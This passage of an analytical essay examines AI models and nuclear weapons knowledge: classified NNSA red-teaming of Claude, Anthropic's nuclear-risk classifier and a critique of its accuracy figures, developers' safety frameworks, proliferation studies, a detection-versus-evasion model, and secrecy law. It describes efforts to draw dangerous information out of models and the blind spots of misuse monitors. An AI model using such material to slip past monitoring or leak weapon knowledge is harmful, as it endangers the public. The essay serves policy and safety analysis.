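The staff might therefore be alarmed by a fluent answer that any weapon designer would recognise as nonsense. They might also mark an answer wrong because no published account agrees with it, when the model has correctly derived something that the government keeps secret. A retired weapon designer could tell the difference but could not lawfully explain it to colleagues without clearances. Even an answer key written from public sources might count as Restricted Data, a possibility that CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* raises for AI output.

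Government experts know the answers, but they can't freely publish a model's scores because the scores could reveal those answers. Suppose they asked a model ten true-or-false questions, then published the questions and its score. If the model got all ten right, anyone with access to it could ask the same questions and learn the correct answers. A score of zero would reveal just as much, because a reader could reverse every answer, while a score of five would reveal very little. Officials therefore have the most reason to withhold detailed results when a model knows a great deal, which is also when the public would most want to hear about them.

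Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If testers reported that a model did well on a particular subject, readers would know to trust its answers on that subject. Silence can be informative too. If NNSA publicly cleared five models and then declined to discuss a sixth, people would guess why. For the same reason, the Department of Energy warns its employees against using "no comment" selectively.

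Testers of biological and chemical risks can be more open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published at their release, reports on their abilities and risks. It includes the scale its outside experts used, on which 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Readers can see this disagreement and trust the result less. If the results of a test of a model's nuclear knowledge are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed.

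### Taking the model to the secrets

Anthropic let people with security clearances do the testing. In April 2024 NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it produce dangerous information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They worked in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in one before. The pilot moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. During the pilot, President Biden told the Department of Energy and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

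Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, citing the sensitivity of the work, though it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore doesn't know whether Claude ever gave correct information that had not been published, or whether NNSA compared Claude with a baseline, such as what the same testers could find with a search engine. The findings would also be dated, since both models came out in the first half of 2024.

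After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

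Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because NNSA could not share secret information and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

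### What 96 per cent measures

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* points out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign.

These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, every wrong label was a harmful prompt that it missed:

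share of prompts that were harmful × 5.2% = 3.8%

The harmful share works out at about 73 per cent. In a test of 300 prompts, that would mean roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 benign ones. Eighty is a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80.

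Real traffic also has a very different mix of harmful and harmless conversations. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations on nuclear subjects are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a tool that looks for something rare. These numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published the real ones.

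The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on some of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together. The company did not say how many false alarms there were or how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

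It did report one unplanned test, in which the classifier flagged prompts from some of its own red-teamers. They had not heard about the classifier and were running routine tests with deliberately worrying prompts. This test was fairer than the one with artificial prompts in one respect, because the red-teamers were not trying to suit the classifier. But deliberately worrying prompts are probably easier to catch than those of someone with a reason to be careful.

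The classifier's misses are unlikely to be random. If they were, the 5.2 per cent miss rate would matter less, because a person working on a weapon would have many such conversations, and the chance of two in a row escaping notice would be 0.052 × 0.052, or about 0.3 per cent. But both the classifier and its test were based on NNSA's list and examples, so if NNSA left out a dangerous kind of conversation, both would have lacked it and the score would not have dropped. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of this testing, which may have inflated the score unless it saved some unused prompts for the final round. The company calls the test preliminary.

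These percentages measure how well the classifier labels conversations by their subject and apparent purpose, not what Claude knows. The classifier could score 96 per cent whether the model it was attached to knew nothing about weapons or could design them. Evidence about Claude's knowledge would have to come from the red-teaming, which is unpublished.

### A magic trick?

Heidy Khlaaf thinks Anthropic has guarded against a danger it never showed was real. According to the AI Now Institute, she considers the company's promise "both a magic trick and security theater", because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal.

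The secrecy of the red-teaming makes her objection hard to answer, because Anthropic can't cite a single occasion on which Claude revealed something it should not have known. A joint announcement with a nuclear weapons agency also suggests that the product is powerful, which can help attract customers. Khlaaf has made a related complaint about Anthropic's cybersecurity claims. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying that the company offered no comparison with existing tools and no false-positive rates, and that holding back a model keeps outside experts from checking the company's claims. Anthropic did publish a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but only for artificial prompts that outsiders have not seen.

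Khlaaf's premise that Claude has seen no secrets is plausible but hard to verify. The September 2026 card lists the training data as public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The internet contains many unconfirmed accounts of nuclear weapons, some of which may be right, and it may contain documents that the government released by mistake. Anthropic cannot certify that its data are free of secrets, because it would need to know the secrets to recognise them. Testers with clearances can at least look for signs of them in the model's answers. Red-teaming was therefore a sensible way to check Khlaaf's premise, even if she is right.

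The other part of her argument, that a model is only as good as its training data, has become harder to defend in 2026. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained an AI model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the latest version solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Those solutions were not in any document the model had read. A model that can do original physics might also work out some of what is in documents it has never seen.

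How much a model could work out by reasoning depends on the kind of knowledge. A physicist can check a result about black holes by following the derivation, and a programmer can check a trained AI model by running it on new data. Weapon designers, however, trust their calculations largely because they have compared them with measurements from real explosions, and most of those measurements are secret. A model can't work out what instruments recorded in the Nevada desert by reasoning alone. Even G. I. Taylor, who skillfully calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion, relied on data from a magazine photograph.

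Still, much of the work on the hydrogen bomb was theoretical. Teller and Ulam proposed their design in 1951, before the test that confirmed it, and by Bethe's account, calculations had exposed the faults of the earlier American design. A model that reasons well might similarly produce promising ideas and discard bad ones. Its user would then face the same obstacle as the Livermore physicists of the 1960s, the need for a test. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest for specifications and test data and weakest for general principles, which are mostly public.

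Current models have other weaknesses that limit how far anyone should trust them on such a subject. In the biological and chemical tests of September 2026, reviewers found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. A novice asking about nuclear weapons would be worse off, because there is no confirmed public answer to check against. Developers are trying to fix these faults, but they can't make up for missing secret data by building a better model.

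Even if Khlaaf is right about everything she says about secrets, the classifier could still be useful for monitoring misuse, which is how Anthropic presents it. Someone who is seriously trying to build a weapon may reveal it by what they ask, even if Claude has nothing valuable to tell them. The classifier's usefulness for this purpose depends on how often it catches such people and how many innocent users it flags, and Anthropic has published neither figure for real traffic.

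Khlaaf's argument would not apply to a model trained on sensitive data, and she has warned against such training. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise proposals to speed up the licensing of nuclear plants by having AI models draft the documents. They argue that this requires giving models access to sensitive nuclear data, which creates a new proliferation risk because commercial models are insecure. Weapon laboratories use these models too. By February 2026, Claude was available across the Livermore laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Using Claude there does not put the laboratory's files into the public version unless somebody trains that version on them.

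### What the companies' own rules cover

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The tests they report are mostly about biology and chemistry, although many of the frameworks use the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which suggests that developers treat all four risks alike.

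In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, tied to a threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon. But the results in the model's *System card* came from biological tests, such as virology tasks and trials measuring how much the model helped with acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic left nuclear and radiological testing to NNSA, which shared only high-level measurements and guidance with the company, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

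By September 2026 Anthropic had removed nuclear weapons from the threshold as well. Its two weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the system card has no section on nuclear ones. The closest remaining test is a separate threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields that might include energy and weapons development. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet this threshold because it was not close to replacing the company's own senior researchers. A model could greatly help a small, weak nuclear programme long before it reached that level.

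The pattern continued with the next version in November. Anthropic's announcement mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these system cards in detail, and his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has headings for biological threats and cyber attacks but none for nuclear weapons.

Amazon takes a similar approach. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) assesses the company's model against a threshold for CBRN weapons, and measures its hazardous knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Scores on those questions are poor evidence of what the model knows about enriched uranium.

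OpenAI has been more explicit about the gap. When it tested its o1 model on nuclear questions in 2024, it acknowledged that using only unclassified information limited what it could assess, and that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy. Its April 2025 framework set a formal threshold for biological and chemical weapons but listed nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework kept all four kinds of weapon under one threshold. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has described a nuclear safeguard built with NNSA, though it offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

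When a system card has no section on nuclear weapons, the public can't tell whether the company decided the risk was low, the government tested the model in secret, or nobody tested it at all. Companies also have good reason to concentrate on biology, where they can test without security clearances and an attacker doesn't need an enrichment plant.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts repeatedly advised starting with the barriers that have kept malicious actors away from nuclear material and the critical systems of nuclear facilities. Those barriers were mostly physical at first, but protecting data and computers became more important as information about the facilities moved online. A test that covers only weapon design would miss any help a model gave in getting past these barriers.

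### Depending on the government

A company that can't grade its own model's answers needs a government willing to do it. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models for national security risks before release. Political changes could undermine such agreements.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to comply, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. It is unclear whether NNSA continued testing Claude. An agency could stop using a product for its own work and still test it for danger, but the order could have ended the only known programme of its kind over a dispute unrelated to nuclear risk.

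The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, has since taken on a larger role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that it has a key part in the government's new voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA is separate from the NNSA, and its expertise is in codes and computer networks, so access to a model would not by itself give it people who can judge an answer about weapon physics.

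Foreign developers are unlikely to bring their models to NNSA, an American weapons agency. But NNSA can download an open-weight model without the developer's permission and test it on its own secure computers, with no company observing. Reporting a bad result may not help, however, because the developer can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

NNSA or the companies could publish some information about these tests without revealing secrets. They could state which models NNSA had examined, how many people took part and for how long, and whether the testers compared the model with ordinary search tools. They could also publish a single overall verdict in the same form for every model, on a fixed schedule, so that silence about one model would not stand out. A verdict that combined results from hundreds of secret questions would not confirm any particular fact about weapons.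 But if they announced that a model had failed, anyone who wanted a bomb would know which model to use. NNSA could delay the announcement until the developer had fixed the problem, but that might never happen for an open-weight model.

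## Which barriers to proliferation could AI lower?

A nuclear weapon programme has to do research, acquire equipment and raw material, produce fissile material, turn it into a weapon, and find a way to deliver it. Specialists mostly agree that AI can help with parts of this work, but they disagree about whether that help would let new countries or groups succeed or would only save time for those who could have managed anyway. Views differ even within the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, where Natasha Bajema thinks AI has changed little so far and Stephen Herzog fears it will make secret programmes much harder to find.

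### An accelerator, not an equaliser

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long study of how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for it, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published it in January 2026. The researchers interviewed specialists, sent them a survey of about 150 questions, and then discussed the answers at a workshop. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries.

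Bajema and Zarka summed up their nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They see AI as speeding up weapons programmes rather than putting them within reach of more actors. Most of the experts who responded thought that AI built for a specific purpose could help with design research if it had good data, and that general-purpose models would help less. They expected small improvements in production, and many doubted that AI would help with the most specialised parts. AI can't make enriched uranium or plutonium, and the experts did not think it significantly reduced the cost or risk of a programme.

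The survey included rating scales, but the published study gives only verbal summaries of the nuclear answers, so readers can't tell whether "most respondents" means 55 per cent or 95 per cent. The researchers chose people who advise governments because little hard evidence exists. These advisers know how weapon programmes work, but they may be slow to notice what the newest models can do. The study warns that the slow pace of the nuclear field can make its experts complacent about AI.

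Bajema and Zarka also ask why anyone building a weapon would use AI. Established methods already work, and a government may prefer them to a tool whose answers are sometimes made up. Several experts remarked that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. This argument is persuasive for a lone amateur but less so for a government that has money and engineers who lack only experience.

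### Does AI still need large datasets?

Much of the study's caution depends on the assumption that AI works only where it has large amounts of relevant data. Data on nuclear weapons are mostly secret, so on this view AI can't do much in this field.

The assumption is sound for AI that learns to predict results from past examples, since few governments have much test data. It is less sound for general-purpose models, which can now solve some problems whose answers nobody has written down, as Anthropic's model did in black hole physics. Allison and Herzog had already argued in 2025 that the view that models only repeat existing knowledge was weakening.

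A shortage of weapon data no longer shows that AI can't help a weapon programme. Much of the work is ordinary engineering, planning and fault-finding, and models have plenty of public material on these. The shortage still matters for checking whether a calculation matches reality. Bajema and Zarka wrote that AI's role could expand dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of physics, began advancing science on their own, or were combined with capable robots. Models have made progress on the first two conditions, though neither would supply fissile material.

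AI might also help a government steal the missing data. The study warns that as weapon programmes digitise their records, attackers could use AI to break in and copy them. That was a more distant worry in 2025 than it is now. Herzog and colleagues open their 2026 article with Anthropic's decision in April to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. A stolen file would be more useful than a model's best guess, since the thief would know it came from a working programme. The thief would still face the problems that Soviet physicists had with Fuchs's reports.

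### Who would gain most?

If data are the limit, the countries with the most data should gain the most from AI. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this argument in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He expects AI to speed up American design work because the United States has the largest record of nuclear tests, with possible benefits for Russia, Britain and France. He names China as a possible exception. It has money and computers but fewer test results, and it might improve its weapons very quickly if it obtained more data or resumed testing. Without test data, he writes, AI is unlikely to change which countries get the bomb.

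Bajema and Zarka think AI could do less for the established nuclear states, whose designs are already highly refined, and suggest that newcomers could gain more. But they expect little benefit for a state without access to secret data. Together, these limits mean that only inexperienced states that have somehow obtained good data would gain a lot in design, and that group is rather small.

Long was writing about design, and most failed programmes never reached that stage. In another essay for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that efforts to stop proliferation have relied more on controlling fissile material than on secrecy. If Panda is right, the important question is whether AI can make that material easier to produce.

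Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers (*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, 2025). Several were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier. One pointed out that a bomb requires far less enrichment than a year's fuel for a large power station, so a secret plant could be much smaller than a commercial one. Interviewees also worried that AI might help researchers avoid dead ends and find new methods.

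The same experts stressed that creating and sustaining a weapon programme is hard. Shaw and colleagues did not seek a consensus, and they left aside whether AI helps people with few skills. Their report is good evidence that informed people are worried about enrichment, but it contains no test or example of AI making enrichment easier. Still, the argument that AI cannot produce uranium is incomplete. A government needs staff as well as factories to produce uranium, and AI would lower the barrier, without removing it, if it let the government manage with fewer specialists or fewer failed attempts.

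### Can a weapon programme absorb AI?

Countries have often obtained useful technology and made poor use of it. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, divides a technology's spread into four stages: people get access to it, put it into use, and reorganise existing systems around it, while other countries try to contain the effects. Something can go wrong at every stage, and Montgomery concludes that the net effect of AI and other new technologies on proliferation is likely to be small.

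Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan, who brought stolen European plans for enrichment machines to Pakistan and later sold the technology abroad. The case is weaker evidence that shared knowledge spreads the bomb than it first appears. The designers had already abandoned the model Khan copied, and the plans were incomplete, inaccurate and didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan put aside a simpler project to pursue the copied design. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, the resulting design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Khan's customers in Iran and Libya had the same difficulties.

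The sales also exposed the customers, because everyone in the network used the same parts and intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory. North Korea did better by choosing a superior design and learning to make the parts itself, but its first test used plutonium, which came from its own reactor programme rather than from Khan.

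Allison and Herzog reply that AI is easier to absorb than a shipment of machinery, because it is already everywhere and most states have people who know how to use it. They draw a comparison with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operators. An engineer can also ask an AI model to suggest why a designer picked one material over another, though the answer may be wrong. Khan's customers could not get such explanations from the plans.

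The reply works well for the early stages of Montgomery's account, getting hold of AI and starting to use it, but less well for reorganising a programme around it. Ukraine's racers already had the skill the army needed, whereas someone can be good with a chatbot without knowing how to run an enrichment plant. Bajema and Zarka add that AI specialists and weapon scientists rarely work in the same organisations, which slows cooperation.

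AI may also help people seeking a weapon avoid some of the attention that exposed Khan's network. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious questions, but nobody can watch an open-weight model on a private machine. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable open model, Pan and Cheng (2025) wrote in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that such a system would be "the perfect assistant" for a terrorist group. They were right about the loss of oversight, but the assistant can't deliver equipment or uranium, and anyone buying those still has to deal with suppliers, shippers and banks.

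### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog turn the question of secrecy into a mathematical model. It won a best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis and is the most explicit argument that AI could bring back the secret nuclear programme. The model compares two scores. One represents the world's ability to detect a secret programme and starts at 50, and the other represents a country's ability to evade detection and starts at 20:

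advantage = evasion − detection

The advantage therefore starts at −30, in favour of the detectors. Evasion grows along an S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

evasion after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−g × t))

The letter g is the growth rate. Detection rises in sudden steps because governments have tended to improve it after a shock. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

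The advantage determines the chance of detection, which is about 90 per cent when detection leads by five points, about 20 per cent when it trails by five, and never below 10 per cent. The model's assumed rate of secret attempts is 0.05 a year, equivalent to ten technically advanced countries each having a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one in any year.

Evasion grows at one of three rates. In the "limited" case it initially doubles every three years, in line with the spread of technologies such as 3D printing. In the "disruptive" case it doubles about every two years, and in the "transformative" case every seven months, as some AI abilities have. Each rate is paired once with ordinary detection, which gains 9 points over ten years, and once with a crash programme that gains 32, making six scenarios. Six more scenarios repeat these but assume opportunism, meaning that up to four times as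 many countries try to proliferate once evasion is far ahead of detection.

| Growth of evasion | Detection | Year in which evasion overtakes | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Ordinary | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Limited | Crash programme | 10.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | Ordinary | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Disruptive | Crash programme | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
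| Transformative | Ordinary | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| Transformative | Crash programme | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The worst result, 1.44, means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade. The paper concludes that better detection can contain the risk from moderate growth in AI but not from very rapid growth. If growth is very rapid, it recommends relying more on controlling the technology itself and on giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

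The authors call the model a heuristic, or an aid to thinking. Nobody can measure either score, and some settings are based on what seems plausible because there is no historical precedent. The model also leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which strongly influence whether a country tries to get nuclear weapons at all. The authors have put an interactive version online so that sceptics can change the settings.

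### How much do the growth rates decide?

In this model the chance of detection collapses within a few points of the moment when the two scores are equal. Before that moment almost every attempt is detected, and afterwards about nine in ten succeed in staying hidden. The results without opportunism therefore follow, almost exactly, from a single line:

expected undetected attempts ≈ 0.045 × years remaining in the decade after evasion overtakes detection

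The rate of attempts, 0.05, multiplied by 0.9 gives 0.045. With transformative growth and ordinary detection, evasion overtakes detection after 1.1 years. That leaves 8.9 years, and 0.045 × 8.9 gives 0.40. Everything else in the model affects this result only by changing when evasion overtakes detection.

That date is very sensitive to the growth rate. Even in the limited case, which continues the trends of 2000 to 2020, evasion overtakes detection in a little over six years. If evasion initially doubled every four and a half years instead of every three, ordinary detection would stay ahead for the whole decade. No one has measured how quickly a country's ability to hide a nuclear programme doubles. The seven-month figure is for AI models' improvement at certain tasks, and doubling a model's programming ability does not make a factory twice as easy to hide.

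The ten-year limit also makes the crash programme look more effective than it would be over a longer period. In the limited case, the programme appears to remove 98 per cent of the risk, but evasion overtakes detection about four months after the decade ends. Over fifteen years, with no further improvements in detection, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21 with the programme and 0.39 without it, a reduction of a little under half.

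Rapid growth in AI defeats detection mainly because evasion has a ceiling of 120, while the best detection in any scenario reaches 82. Evasion that grows quickly enough must eventually overtake detection. The other ceilings tested, which ranged from 100 to 140, were also all above 82. With a ceiling of 80, the crash programme would regain the lead in year six however fast evasion grew, and the expected number of undetected attempts in the transformative case would fall from 0.39 to about 0.22. Choosing a ceiling means assuming an answer to the question the two sides dispute, which is whether a determined country could eventually hide its factories from the best available detection.

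The paper also assumes that detection improves by the same steps whether AI stalls or doubles every seven months, although it acknowledges that AI might greatly improve surveillance too. None of the six scenarios has both sides speeding up together.

One of the paper's policy claims is that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the transformative cases. Under the paper's own formula, the risk would fall by only about 6 per cent, because the chance of escaping detection would drop from 90 to 85 per cent.

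Finally, a programme can stay hidden and still fail to produce a bomb. Most projects that started after 1970 failed, but the model has no term for failure. It also treats detection as a single event, when a real programme would risk detection for years. The model still shows that timing matters, because a new detection method prevents far more proliferation if it arrives before evasion has caught up than if it arrives a few years later. But its estimate of the danger depends almost entirely on numbers that the authors had to choose.

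### AI for finding secret programmes

Governments and inspectors already use AI to look for weapon programmes. Pan and Cheng report that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has used it for years to monitor nuclear testing and proliferation abroad. Two US national laboratories are developing a model to detect irregularities in data from plants that process spent nuclear fuel and alert inspectors to possible theft or diversion. The IAEA hopes to use AI to review its surveillance footage faster, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses it to tell explosions from earthquakes.

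Trade records can also help detect a secret programme, because it still has to buy things. Shaw and colleagues describe a project from 2019 and 2020 in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, a research organisation, applied machine learning to public data on nuclear trade. The project found twice as many potentially risky companies and people as earlier manual work had, and produced 50 new leads from more than four million records. Shaw and colleagues do not say how many of the leads turned out to matter, but 50 are few enough for people to check by hand, unlike the full set of records.

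The objection about data also applies to detection. Allison and Herzog count only four clear secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which is far too few to train a model to recognise one. Developers can instead train a model on normal activity and have it flag departures. This produces more false alarms, and a country that knows what counts as normal can try to imitate it.

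Montgomery's argument also applies to those trying to detect weapon programmes, since they too have to absorb the new technology. Inspectors need permission from the countries they inspect, and Allison and Herzog note that promising methods can sit unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrecy or validation. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticises members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for again sidelining such uses of AI at a 2025 meeting. Pan and Cheng think companies have too little reason to build these tools. They propose a tax on AI developers based on how much their models add to the risk, with a discount for those who help detect weapon programmes.

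### States and groups, fission and fusion

AI could matter most to a state that has no nuclear weapons but does have industry, engineers and a government that listens to them. Such a state could use AI at every stage, and a shorter programme would have less time to be discovered. With the invented 10 per cent yearly chance of discovery used earlier, a seventeen-year programme has about a 17 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout. If AI shortened the programme to twelve years, that chance would rise to 28 per cent. But if AI also helped those looking for the programme and raised the yearly chance of discovery to 14 per cent, the gain would disappear. The available evidence does not show which effect would be larger. AI would probably help a badly run state less, because it would not remove the kind of fear and interference that ruined Iraq's programme.

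Even a well-run state without nuclear weapons would seek a fission weapon first. For a state that already has fission weapons and wants a hydrogen bomb, the main barrier is testing, and AI lowers that barrier only if simulations can replace test explosions. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to improve such simulations, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out few tests to check them against. AI might help one of these states reach a promising thermonuclear design sooner, but it would help much less in deciding whether to trust the design. The countries best placed to make that judgement already have hydrogen bombs.

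For a terrorist group, the main barrier to a fission device is still getting the fissile material. Bajema and Zarka think AI would mainly give such groups quicker access to public information. Enrichment, which worried some of the people Shaw and colleagues interviewed, would still require a plant, equipment and years of secrecy. The danger would be greater if a group had already stolen enough material, because advice on practical problems might then make up for some of its inexperience. No published test has measured how much that advice would help. A hydrogen bomb would remain out of the group's reach even with AI.

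## Can the output of an AI model be legally secret?

Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue in a CITP Blog post that the Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive* in 1979, may apply to AI models. Because Restricted Data is born secret, a model's answer could be secret even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources.

They suggest that if people can extract nuclear secrets from an open-weight model's published parameters, the parameters themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

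Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability when a model outputs nuclear weapon information, even if the information came from public sources. No court has ruled on such a case. To win one, the government would have to show that someone communicated Restricted Data, prove what that person intended or had reason to believe, and ask for a remedy that a court could grant.

### Was the answer Restricted Data?

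A model that repeats the government's two declassified sentences about the hydrogen bomb reveals no secret, but one that reproduced a stolen blueprint would. The hard case is an answer that combines unconfirmed public accounts in a new way. Zhang and Henderson rely on the government's 1979 argument that disclosing concepts together for the first time can be dangerous. But Judge Warren never had to decide whether a combination of wholly public facts can be secret, so his ruling supports their case less than they suggest.

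The Department of Energy's secrecy regulation requires a review of new documents that incorporate possibly classified information from the open literature, which implies that copying a published claim into a new document can make that document secret. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information. They could not personally classify every answer a chatbot gives, although they could classify a whole subject. The department does not appear to have said publicly how these rules apply to AI.

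AI models also make things up, and it is unclear whether a mistaken design counts as "data" about weapons. A prosecutor who proved that an answer was secret would come close to confirming that it was right. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, explains that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets. When prosecutors accused Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 of passing documents to Israel, some of them containing Restricted Data, they charged him with espionage instead. A trial over a chatbot would be riskier, because anyone who learned from the trial that an answer was accurate could ask the same model for more.

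### Who communicated it, and what did they expect?

The U.S. Code punishes "whoever" communicates Restricted Data to another person. The law doesn't recognise intent in a model, and a court can't imprison one, so the government would have to charge a person or a company. The easiest person to prosecute would be a user who coaxed a real secret out of a model and posted it online. The case against the developer is less clear, because its staff may never have seen the model's answer.

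Few developers intend to harm the United States, so prosecutors would have to rely on the Act's lower standard, "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seems to have taken the editors' reason to believe as given once he found the article's contents potentially harmful. They argue that a court could treat a developer the same way, especially one that had warned about the danger. They cite Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to seeing models pose real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. If they are right, a company's honest warning could become evidence against it, which would give companies a reason to issue fewer warnings.

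The comparison with 1979 is imperfect, though, because officials had read Morland's article and told the editors that it contained Restricted Data. A developer who expects models to become more dangerous may not know that any particular answer contains a secret. The developer would find it much harder to claim ignorance if NNSA's testers had reported a specific leak and it released the model anyway. A criminal court would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Warren did not need to grant a preliminary injunction.

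The number of users complicates matters further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who receives a certain answer has a one in a million chance of misusing it. If three million people receive it, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The developer then has good reason to expect harm from all the answers together, even though it has no reason to expect harm from any single one. Congress wrote the offence long before one company could hold millions of separate conversations, and its wording does not settle whether a court should consider each answer separately or all of them together.

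The U.S. Code has a separate offence for insiders, which applies even if they expected no harm and also covers contractors of any federal agency. Several leading developers have sold their models to federal agencies, so its wording may cover them. A prosecutor would still have to show that the company had reason to believe the data were Restricted Data, and the penalty is only a fine.

### Can parameters contain a secret?

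A model's parameters are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and nobody can open the file and read a sentence about weapons. The wording of the main offence still gives Zhang and Henderson some support, because it covers any "instrument" or "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". A file can incorporate a secret that people need a computer to extract, as an encrypted document does. The list of covered items also includes the word "model", though Congress presumably meant physical models.

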